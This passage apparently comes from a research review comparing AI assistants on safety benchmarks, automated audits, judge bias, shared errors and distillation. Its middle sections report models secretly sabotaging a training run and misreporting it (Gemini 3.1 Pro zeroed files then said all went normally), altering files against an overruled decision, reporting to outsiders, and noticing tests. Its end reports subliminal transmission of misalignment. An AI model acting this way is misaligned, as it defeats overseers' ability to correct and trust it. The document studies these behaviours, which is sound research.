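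OpenAI publishes a detailed specification of how its models should act, but its five models still disagreed strongly with one another on more than 26,000 requests. In many of these cases, the rules conflicted or could be read in several ways.

### Scoring responses to harmful requests

Many benchmarks score behaviour directly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results for leading models from HELM Safety, a set of tests run at Stanford University. One of them, HarmBench, consists of harmful requests. Another, XSTest, includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A companion page from the Future of Life Institute (2025) gives average scores on AIR, a broader Stanford test of risky requests. Higher scores are better on all three:

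| Model | HarmBench | XSTest | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 235B | not tested | not tested | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | not tested | not tested | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

These assistants all look alike on XSTest, but their scores on HarmBench vary very widely. A claim that two assistants have similar values therefore depends heavily on the test, and tests on which every assistant scores close to 1 can't support it.

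Assistants with similar average scores can also behave differently. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were only 0.03 apart on AIR overall, but GPT-5 scored 0.98 to Claude's 0.81 on system and operational risks, while Claude scored 0.88 to GPT-5's 0.83 on harmful content. The Chinese models were no more alike than the American ones, with Qwen3 scoring well above GLM and DeepSeek.

A developer's assistant can behave very differently from one release to the next, so findings about one version may not hold for its successor. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to persuade someone of plainly harmful ideas, such as support for mass murder or human trafficking. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted this less than 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted it 35% of the time, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did so almost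 every time.

### Having one model probe another

Most benchmarks send one message and score one reply. Deception and flattery often take longer to appear, and paying people to hold thousands of long conversations is expensive. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a program that automates these conversations. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed. A language model called the auditor then plays the user, writes the system prompt and invents the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on traits such as deception or sycophancy (excessive praise and agreement).

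The first audit used 111 seeds on 14 models. Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest for sycophancy, close to 0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, about 0.007. The Claude family thus covered almost the entire range of scores across all developers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a larger internal audit, with about 4,100 sessions per model. The judge scores every transcript on every trait, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. A trait's average score therefore depends largely on how many scenarios could have brought it out, so a score of 0.04 for flattery would not mean that a model flatters people 4% of the time. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models.

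Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the public test to 181 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each audited every model once per seed, and three judges from different developers scored each model's 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best, and about equally well. However, the audit normally ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without hidden reasoning, which could explain some of the difference between them and other developers' models.

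Some models also recognise that they are being tested. Recent Claude models said so more often than Gemini 3 Pro, so they may behave better in audits than elsewhere. Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, which cut such remarks by a median of 47% among the Claude models, but rates of bad behaviour stayed broadly similar for most models. This is some evidence that the models don't behave better just because they recognise a test, though it is weak because they can recognise one without mentioning it.

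The auditor can influence the results too. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri auditors different background material for tests of coding assistants and found that this could change the tested model's scores. Audits of Kimi and Claude are comparable only if the auditors had the same instructions and material.

Audits like these are good at finding out what a model can do, but less good at ranking developers. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models 20 times each through a scenario in which the model was a research assistant at a fictional AI laboratory. The laboratory's team planned to train away another model's ability to report on its own internal states, and the project lead had overruled the assistant's objection on that model's behalf.

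Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run it overwrote the files needed for the change with zeros and then reported that everything had gone normally. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Several of those ten interfered openly, pausing the work or altering files without permission but telling the team.

Among Claude models, the number of open interventions ranged from 2 in 20 for Opus 4.7 to 13 in 20 for Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence intervals for those rates (about 3–30% and 43–82%) don't overlap, so the difference between these two versions from one developer is very unlikely to be chance. GPT-5.5 falls between them at 7 in 20, and its interval overlaps with both.

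The researchers warn against using their figures to rank the models. They adjusted the scenario while testing it mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a version adjusted to another model might have led that model to behave the same way. Gemini's secrecy is still striking, because the scenario was also adjusted using Opus 4.5, which never acted in secret.

Anthropic has a stake in these comparisons. It wrote Petri, and it reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 that the model behaved better than other developers' models. It has since handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Anthropic has also released an add-on that tests a model with the real product's system prompt and surrounding software, which should make the results more relevant to what users experience.

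### Judges that favour their own family

Nearly all these studies rely on AI judges, and a judge may prefer answers from its own developer's models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models favoured their own judgements, and those of related models, even after the researchers accounted for real differences in quality.

An assistant's apparent preference for itself can depend on the name it is given. Researchers asked GPT-4o to write either "GPT" or "Claude" next to each of a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. On the public website, its choices favoured GPT 90% of the time. Through the API, where no system prompt told it what it was, they did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. The figure rose to 91% when a system prompt told the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.4% when the prompt told it that it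 was Claude.

Pairing words with names is a very different task from scoring a transcript, but researchers should probably still avoid telling a judge model which model it is or whose answers it is reading. Hiding the names may not be enough, because the strongest models can recognise the big developers' writing without them.

With judges from two developers, one can estimate the bias. Suppose that model $m$'s score from judge $j$ is

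$$y_{mj} = \alpha_m + \beta_j + \delta\,[\text{same developer}] + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

where $\alpha_m$ is the model's quality, $\beta_j$ is the judge's general leniency and $\delta$ is the bonus for its own family. Take these invented ratings for honesty out of 10:

| | Claude's answers | GPT's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude as judge | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT as judge | 7.2 | 7.4 |

The Claude judge puts Claude ahead by 1.0, and the GPT judge puts it behind by 0.2. If each judge gives its own developer's model the same bonus, Claude's real lead is the average of the two gaps, 0.4, and the bonus is half the difference between them, 0.6.

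Averaging scores over a panel of judges, as *Petri 2.0* did, reduces the judges' bias towards their own developers' models but doesn't remove it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each supplied a third of the judges, so their models would keep a third of the advantage, while Grok would get none. Contreras never let a judge rate models from its own developer. That removes the advantage, but different models then face different judges, some of which are stricter than others.

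Zhang and colleagues had three models check 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's specification. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, compared with 35.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 36.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude seems to have applied the specification more strictly. The gap between Claude and o3 could easily be mistaken for favouritism by o3 towards other OpenAI models, but Gemini flagged nearly the same share as o3.

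Even if a judge model does favour assistants from its own developer, this may be because the developer trained them all towards the same idea of a good answer, rather than because the judge prefers related models as such. A Claude judge might then also favour Kimi's answers if they sounded like Claude's, and a similarity in style would look like a similarity in values.

AI judges also share tendencies that a mixed panel can't cancel out. In Contreras's study, their verbosity ratings correlated much more strongly with word count (0.87) than human ratings did (0.44). The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness agreed better with the AI judges' ratings than with people's. Checking one AI measure against another can therefore make both look sounder than they are.

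### Looking inside one model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure a trait without any judge. The assistant axis, described in the previous section, is one such measure. Persona vectors apply the same subtraction of average activations to single traits such as flattery:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{flattering}} - \bar{h}_{\text{honest}}$$

The position of a new answer along the direction $v$ then shows how strongly the model is representing flattery. Researchers can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations and see whether the answers become more flattering, which tests whether the direction affects behaviour or only accompanies it. Comparing positions along $v$ within one model can show whether a long conversation or extra training has shifted its character.

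Comparing directions in the two models' activations can't directly show whether Kimi flatters users more than Llama. The activations may be lists of different lengths, and then the angle between the directions can't be calculated. Even if the lengths match, the angle isn't meaningful, because the order and orientation of the numbers are accidents of training.

Suppose a tiny model represents each text with two numbers, and flattery increases the first, so that $v = (1, 0)$. Now swap the two numbers everywhere and rearrange the weights to match. The new model produces exactly the same text as the old one, but its flattery direction is $(0, 1)$, at a right angle to the original. A naive comparison would find nothing in common between two models that behave identically. More generally, if $Q$ is any rotation and $W$ is the next layer's weights, then

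$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh$$

so a model can rotate its internal representation freely as long as the next layer undoes the rotation.

Models that started from the same weights are a partial exception, since their internal numbers will often still correspond. For unrelated models, researchers can run the same thousand texts through both and check whether each model's own flattery direction ranks them similarly. Similar rankings would show that the two models represent flattery in similar ways, but not that they flatter users equally often. Outsiders can't make this comparison with Claude because Anthropic doesn't release its weights.

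### Which differences recur

The best-supported difference between developers is how readily their models comply with harmful requests. Stanford's benchmarks and the persuasion tests used different prompts and scoring, but recent GPT and Claude models were stricter than Gemini in both. In the first Petri audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest overall scores for misaligned behaviour, around 0.15, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 0.4. GPT-4o also scored high, so the pattern fits OpenAI's later models better than its models as a whole.

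Grok 4 had the lowest scores on HarmBench and AIR. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often gave answers far from those of the other models. Claude's unusual answers tended to be refusals, whereas Grok told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. In *Petri 2.0*, Grok 4 had a distinctive tendency to take actions nobody had requested and then misreport them.

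The evidence on initiative is more mixed. GPT models took the fewest surprising actions of their own in *Petri 2.0*. The first Petri audit included scenarios in which the model came across wrongdoing at a fictional company. GPT-5 scored about 0.25 for trying to report it to outsiders. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8, and Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only slightly lower. The difference between GPT-5 and Claude fits the emphasis on efficiency in OpenAI's models and on ethical responsibility in Anthropic's. But GPT-5's score fell below 0.05 when the system prompt no longer gave it freedom to act, and the other models' scores also dropped. By summer 2026, GPT-5.5 was intervening in the laboratory scenario more often than Claude Opus 4.7.

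Kimi appears in only a few of these comparisons. In the first Petri audit, Kimi K2 scored above 0.4 for misaligned behaviour, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o and far from Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also had one of the highest scores for deceiving users. In the laboratory scenario, Kimi K2.6 intervened openly in 10 of 20 runs, well within the range of the Claude models, but so did DeepSeek V4 and both GPT models.

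## How alike are assistants that were not copied from one another?

A trait that many assistants share, such as Kimi's and Claude's readiness to intervene in the laboratory scenario, is not evidence of copying. To recognise copying, researchers first need to know how alike assistants are when their developers worked separately. Such assistants are very alike, especially in the ideas and examples they choose.

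### Similar answers to open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model, and their main analysis covers 25 models. They converted the answers into embeddings and measured how similar the embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

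Two different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases. Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

That last comparison sets a very low bar. As Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, two answers to the same request share a subject and a format whoever writes them. They built a stricter baseline from pairs of answers that met the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so the least similar models in the original study, at 0.71, gave answers that were no more alike than these.

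The metaphors themselves are better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, and 80.5% compared time to a river. In the original team's answers from 43 open-weight models, the share was 90.2%. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and they might do so as often as the models do. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

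### Comparing models with people

Parikh's census of one-word answers avoids both problems, because it needs no embeddings and human data already exist for 20 of its 96 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers, according to Parikh. Some examples show how far apart the two groups can be:

| Answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
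| Oak (a tree) | 31% | 95% |
| Orange (a fruit) | 14% | 0.4% |
| Tomato (a vegetable) | 11% | 0.2% |
| Doctor (an occupation) | 33% | 32% |
| United States (a country) | 66% | 0.2% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in every category except occupations and countries. The people were American students in about 2004, and most named their own country. A broader group would probably have agreed less. The procedures also differed, since people listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave one word.

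Models tend to agree even when they avoid the most common answer. When they named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. The top answer was the most frequent word in general use in only 14 of the 96 categories, so word frequency alone doesn't explain the agreement. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

To score how conventional each model is, Parikh averaged the surprisal of its answers,

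$$s = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is roughly the share of other models' answers that match. Each extra bit means that an answer is half as common among the other models. Models from the leading American labs averaged 1.54 bits and models from Chinese labs 1.59, so Kimi and Claude would share many answers even if Moonshot's engineers had never used Claude.

Creativity tests show the same pattern. Wenger and Kenett found that different models' answers to these tests were more alike than different people's answers, according to *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026).

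### Plots and sentences

The similarity extends to long texts. For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 published short stories and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each write stories from the same premises. An AI model then described every story by 304 features, such as how often it jumps in time and how openly it states its moral.

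The five models' stories clustered together, apart from the human ones. The AI stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot, while people used more flashbacks and gave their protagonists more morally ambiguous choices. The average human story was at the 71st percentile for rarity and the average AI story at the 49th. Some of that gap may arise because AI stories outnumbered human ones five to one, making human choices look rarer. The human stories also came from many authors, while the AI stories came from only five models.

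Recent assistants share a dense sentence style that is hard to read. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) studied four Claude models, three GPT-5.6 models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. All nine used rare word combinations more often than people do in similar texts. They also more often paired lifeless subjects with verbs that normally need living ones, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". Most stacked nouns and, in conversation, dropped optional words such as "that".

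The subject matter might have required such sentences, so the researchers translated each one into Japanese and back, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning. Most of the features became less common, so plainer wording had been possible. Text from older Llama models changed little. Kimi shares this style with GPT-5.6 and GLM-5 as well as Claude, so a reader who notices it in Kimi could easily mistake it for a particular resemblance to Claude.

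### The same wrong answers

Two models can agree simply because both are right, so shared mistakes are better evidence of similarity. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

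Many of the 349 models are related, but this explains little of the agreement. Kim and colleagues estimated that two models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, would give the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Among the 71 models, coming from the same company raised agreement by about two percentage points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two models of average accuracy. Among the 349 models, the two effects were closer, at about seven and five points.

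Closely related models agree much more often than the average pair, which agrees on 60% of shared errors. Two Llama models, one built on the other's text-only version, agreed on 97%. An early Palmyra model from Writer and Google's text-unicorn agreed on 99.87%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two, but separate development is very unlikely to explain such high agreement. A later Writer model, Palmyra X5, gives almost the same short answers as Alibaba's Qwen3.

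Overall agreement is harder to interpret, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure of chance-adjusted agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. For accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and questions with $n$ options,

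$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong and happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 four-option questions right. Both are right on 72 and both wrong on 12, choosing the same wrong option on nine of those 12. They agree on 81 questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.81. Unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree on a proportion of 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653 of the questions, which gives a $\kappa$ of 0.45. Two unrelated models that were each 95% accurate would agree about 90% of the time, but their $\kappa$ would be 0.

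The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option. It replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the average over questions of

$$\sum_o p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

and the accuracies with the average probability that each model gives to the correct option. This captures how confident the models are as well as what they choose. One consequence is that a model compared with itself scores below 1 whenever it is unsure, so this measure also needs a within-model baseline.

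A positive $\kappa$ doesn't show that two models have a common origin. The formula assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but test writers often include one meant to mislead. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

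Some shared "errors" come from mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes questions on which all or nearly all of 37 models chose the same supposedly wrong answer because the question was flawed. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) also attributes shared errors to some models' preference for a particular answer letter.

A shuffled comparison can account for each model's preference for certain answer options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used one for GPT-4.1 and a Claude Haiku model, which chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%). These preferences alone would have produced agreement on only 31%.

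Models also share mistakes outside multiple-choice tests. When writing code in the language Rust, they sometimes refer to modules that don't exist, an error that a wrong answer key can't explain. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), 55% of the invented module names came from more than one model, compared with 25% of other invented items. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

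Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. An accurate model makes fewer careless errors, so a larger share of its remaining errors probably comes from misleading or flawed questions. If this trend has continued, the background level for today's assistants is higher than these 2025 figures.

### Why separate developers get similar assistants

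Much of the agreement seems to begin in pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) could get base models to give similar answers through prompting alone. Training models on example answers could reveal and strengthen convergence but not create it.

One-word answers partly support this. Parikh took the most popular answers in each category, about six of them, and checked which one each base model considered most likely. The base models put the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. Post-training then made the models much more likely to give that answer. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1, the results at each stage were:

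| Stage | Answers matching the overall favourite | "Serendipity" when told to pick a word |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 0% |
| After training on example answers | 54% | 14% |
| After training on preferences between answers | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% |

"Serendipity" fits Fortier and colleagues' account less well. The base model never gave it in 199 samples, and the word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million training examples, yet it became the most common answer. Fine-tuning may have revealed a preference too weak to show up in those samples, or it may have created a new one.

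Base models could have learned their preferences from human writing or from the assistant text now common on the web. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI-written training data might explain the similarity between models, but they didn't test this. The OLMo results can't show which source was responsible either, because the training data contained plenty of both kinds of text.

Developers may also use the same public datasets, or buy example answers and ratings from the same suppliers. That could easily give several assistants the same quirk, but companies disclose too little about their purchases for outsiders to estimate the effect. Different post-training can make models less alike. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 share a base model, but their most common answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories.

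Experiments provide direct evidence that similar rewards can make assistants' styles alike. Clark and colleagues suspected that the dense style comes from rewarding models for solving mathematics and coding problems, where brevity helps and no person has to read the result. When they trained a model with a penalty for length, its language became less like that of people. It also shifted towards shorter forms in constructions that had not appeared in training. In the OLMo family, rare word combinations were more common in the assistant than in the base model, and more common still in the reasoning model. Two companies could therefore produce the same awkward sentences by rewarding short solutions to the same kinds of problem.

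Ratings could have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer to a set of open-ended requests, and people often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. The scores from reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, correlated less with people's ratings when the answers were of similar quality. The researchers argue that training then favours one answer where people would accept several. However, correlations usually fall when the items being compared differ less, so this result alone is weak evidence for their argument.

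AI judges may also make assistants more alike. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Developers who use such judges in training may be rewarding answers that sound like the judge's.

Companies also compete on the same benchmarks. Kwon and Zou found that mathematics and programming were among the five most common topics for all four model families, even when the prompt suggested no topic. The families differed greatly, however, in how often they wrote about each subject. Kwon and Zou think the overlap may reflect how important both subjects are in benchmarks, but it could equally reflect what users want.

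Finally, developers openly ask for similar traits. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, and Anthropic's constitution describe how each company wants its models to behave, and both call for honesty, helpfulness and care about harm. These documents could explain why two assistants decline the same request politely, but not why both say "oak". Even on values, they leave much unspecified, given how often five OpenAI models disagreed under a single specification.

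These causes affect different layers of resemblance, so ruling out one of them says little about the others.

### Why similar assistants are still easy to tell apart

These findings are compatible with the near-perfect attribution described earlier, because two models can make nearly all the same choices and still be easy to tell apart if their few differences are reliable.

Suppose writing a page involves 100 independent choices between two options. Models A and B always make the same choice on 95 of them. On the other five, A takes the first option 80% of the time and B takes it 20% of the time. On average, two pages by different models will match on 96.6 of the 100 choices, and two pages by the same model will match on 98.4. A reader would hardly notice the difference, but a classifier that looks only at those five choices and picks the model that most of them favour will be right 94%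 of the time. With 15 such choices from a longer text, it will be right more than 99% of the time.

Homogeneity studies average over all the choices, while a classifier can ignore the 95 that don't help it distinguish the assistants. The fingerprints that Parikh built from one-word answers work the same way. Related models also share particular rare answers. A model's nearest neighbour belonged to its own family in 56 of 93 cases, whereas a general tendency to give unusual answers would have produced about 43.

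Other studies found both similarities and differences between models in a single dataset. Russell and colleagues found that AI stories clustered together, but a classifier using only narrative features could still tell the five models and the human authors apart with an average F1 score of 68.4%, compared with about 17% for guessing. For example, Claude's plots escalated unusually little, and GPT's often relied on gossip.

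For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers and counted how many of the 25 models had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if each model's answers were unlike any other model's. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that it would be about 22 if answers from the same model were no more alike than answers from different models.

A successful classifier therefore can't rule out copying, and a high similarity score can't establish it.

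### The difficulty of finding an uncopied pair

Copying can't be ruled out in any of this section's comparisons, because most developers keep their training data secret and nearly every recent model was trained on text written by other companies' assistants. The match between Palmyra and text-unicorn shows that a comparison group can also contain closely related models whose relationship nobody has disclosed.

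Training on Claude's text from the web is not a serious problem for an accusation against a particular company. Other recent models were trained on that text too, so comparing Kimi's similarity to Claude with theirs removes that effect. But if several of those models were themselves distilled from Claude, their average similarity to it will be too high, and the test could miss real copying.

Recent models can't show how alike assistants would have become if they had never been trained on each other's text, and older ones help only a little. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored 2.06 bits in the census, so its answers were less conventional than those of most other models tested. Later models may have become more alike because they were trained on one another's text, but changes in post-training could also explain the difference.

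In a cleaner test, two teams would each train a model on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using only human-written answers for post-training. If both models still named an oak and compared time to a river, assistants could not have learned those habits only from one another.

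## What passes to a model trained on another assistant's answers?

Outsiders can rarely be sure which commercial assistants learned from which, but researchers can train a student model on the answers of a teacher they have chosen. They then compare the student with a copy of the same original model trained on different data. If the two behave differently, the teacher's answers are the likely cause.

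### Wording

Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B on the same UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. The accuracy with which their attribution classifier told the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The shared training data had made the two models' answers about as hard to tell apart as answers from a single Llama model under two sampling methods, which the classifier distinguished with 59.6% accuracy.

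The researchers also trained one copy of the base Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's answers to the same prompts. The classifier identified which copy had written a text 98.9% of the time. Since the copies had identical pretraining, the difference in their writing must come from the answers they were trained on.

Neither result shows directly that a student writes like its teacher. Llama and Gemma might have become more similar after training on any shared set of answers, including human-written ones. A more direct test would be to train the classifier on the teachers' texts and check whether it attributes each student's texts to the right teacher.

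An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), compared ChatGPT with models trained on its answers. The models became more like ChatGPT in style as the amount of training data grew. People rated their answers highly, but the models did no better than their base models on standard benchmarks. Their answers were typically fluent, confident and well structured, but wrong. The models also picked up ChatGPT's safety style, which hinted that more than wording can pass to a model trained this way.

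Later work suggests that training on another assistant's answers can change a student model's ability as well as its manner. An experiment described below found that students can gain ability from correct, step-by-step answers. But according to *why does off model sft degrade capabilities*, training on another model's outputs can also worsen a student's performance by disrupting its own style of reasoning. A Qwen model trained on Llama's outputs quickly recovered its performance when researchers began its answers with text from the original Qwen.

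### The name

The LessWrong experiments from July 2026, introduced in the first section, tested whether a student model calls itself by its teacher's name after training on answers that never mention that name. The experimenters used No Robots, a dataset of everyday requests with human-written answers. They removed role-playing chats and replaced the human answers with answers from GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3. They dropped every item that named a model or laboratory or referred to AI, about 1.2% of the total, and kept 1,000 items per teacher. They used the original human answers as a control.

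The training was light. The experimenters used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights $W$ alone and learns a small addition to them. Apart from a scaling factor,

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is called the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the rank of 8 used here means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

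They then asked each student 22 questions such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each and with no system prompt. For the base model OLMo-3-32B, the results were:

| Teacher | Students naming the teacher's family | Control trained on human answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 45.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.8% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.0% | 2.8% |

Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on this model.

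The control, trained on human answers, matters most for GPT. The untrained model named GPT 25.6% of the time, and comparing against it would have put the effect of GPT-4o's answers at 45 points instead of 25, because human answers alone also raised the figure. They did so partly by making the model more likely to name any model at all. *who do llms self identify as* describes a similar pattern soon after ChatGPT's release, when almost any model trained to be an assistant would name OpenAI as its maker.

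How can a student learn a name that is not in its training data? The experimenters' explanation is that it already knows the name from pretraining. The web contains many conversations in which a speaker with Claude's style is called Claude, so a model trained to write in that style also becomes more likely to use that name. One can express this roughly as

$$P(\text{name} \mid \text{style}) \propto P(\text{style} \mid \text{name})\,P(\text{name})$$

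The control named GPT about 16 times as often as Claude. For the student to name them equally often, its new style would have to be about 16 times as common in Claude's text as in GPT's. The style would have to be even more distinctive for a rarer name. In OLMo-3's pretraining text, ChatGPT is mentioned about 950 times as often as DeepSeek, which may be why DeepSeek-V3's answers had so little effect.

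These counts are approximate because searches for "Claude" and "Gemini" also find mentions of painters and the constellation, and some early matches for "GPT-4" referred to an unrelated trading system. Still, the experimenters found a much wider range of assistant names in OLMo-3's data than in older collections.

Their results on nine base models fit the explanation. All of them except Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT, called themselves GPT more often after training on GPT-4o's answers. Only models with more recent pretraining data also called themselves Claude after training on Claude's answers, and only Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 called themselves Gemini after training on Gemini's. Size seemed to matter too, since the larger OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5 models adopted the names Claude and GPT more readily than the smaller ones.

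Students also tended to name the wrong version. For example, a Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers identified itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This error is easier to explain if the student recognised a style and recalled the famous name that went with it than if the answers carried a hidden signature of Sonnet 4. The detectors in the attribution study made the same kind of mistake.

To check whether style was responsible, the experimenters took the three post-trained models with the largest effects and trained them on the caveman versions of Sonnet 4's answers. The effect almost disappeared in two of them. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, 28 of the original 66 percentage points remained, so something in the content of the answers must also have pointed to Claude.

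The follow-up *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating* tests what happens when GPT writes the answers while imitating Claude. Going by the title, the student inherits GPT's traits rather than Claude's. If so, prompting GPT to imitate Claude changes the features a reader would notice but leaves others that the student can still associate with GPT.

Post-trained models gave much less consistent results. Of ten such models, Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3.1 and the largest Qwen3.5 changed most. The base versions of Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B were also more susceptible than the post-trained versions. The likely reason is that developers had taught the post-trained models their own names, and the more strongly a model has learned its name, the harder that is to undo.

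The experimenters ran each combination only once and did not tune the training settings. The effective sample is also smaller than 176, because the eight answers to each question tend to be alike. If they were identical, there would be only 22 independent observations. The Claude result would still be more than four standard errors from the control, but the GPT-4o result would be less than two. Results could also vary between training runs.

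The largest Qwen3.5 model kept its political views when it took on a new name, as the first section described. But it had been trained only on everyday answers, and a larger set that included politics might have changed its views as well.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

The training text in the self-naming experiments had a style that people can recognise. In subliminal learning, however, traits pass to a model through data that seem unrelated to them.

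In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano in a system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of numbers and punctuation, and trained a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers generated without the owl prompt had no such effect.

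Harmful tendencies passed in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes a model give hostile answers on other subjects. A student trained on this model's number lists gave misaligned answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. Both rates compared with less than 1% for the controls. Some of the students' answers recommended murder, which the training data had never mentioned.

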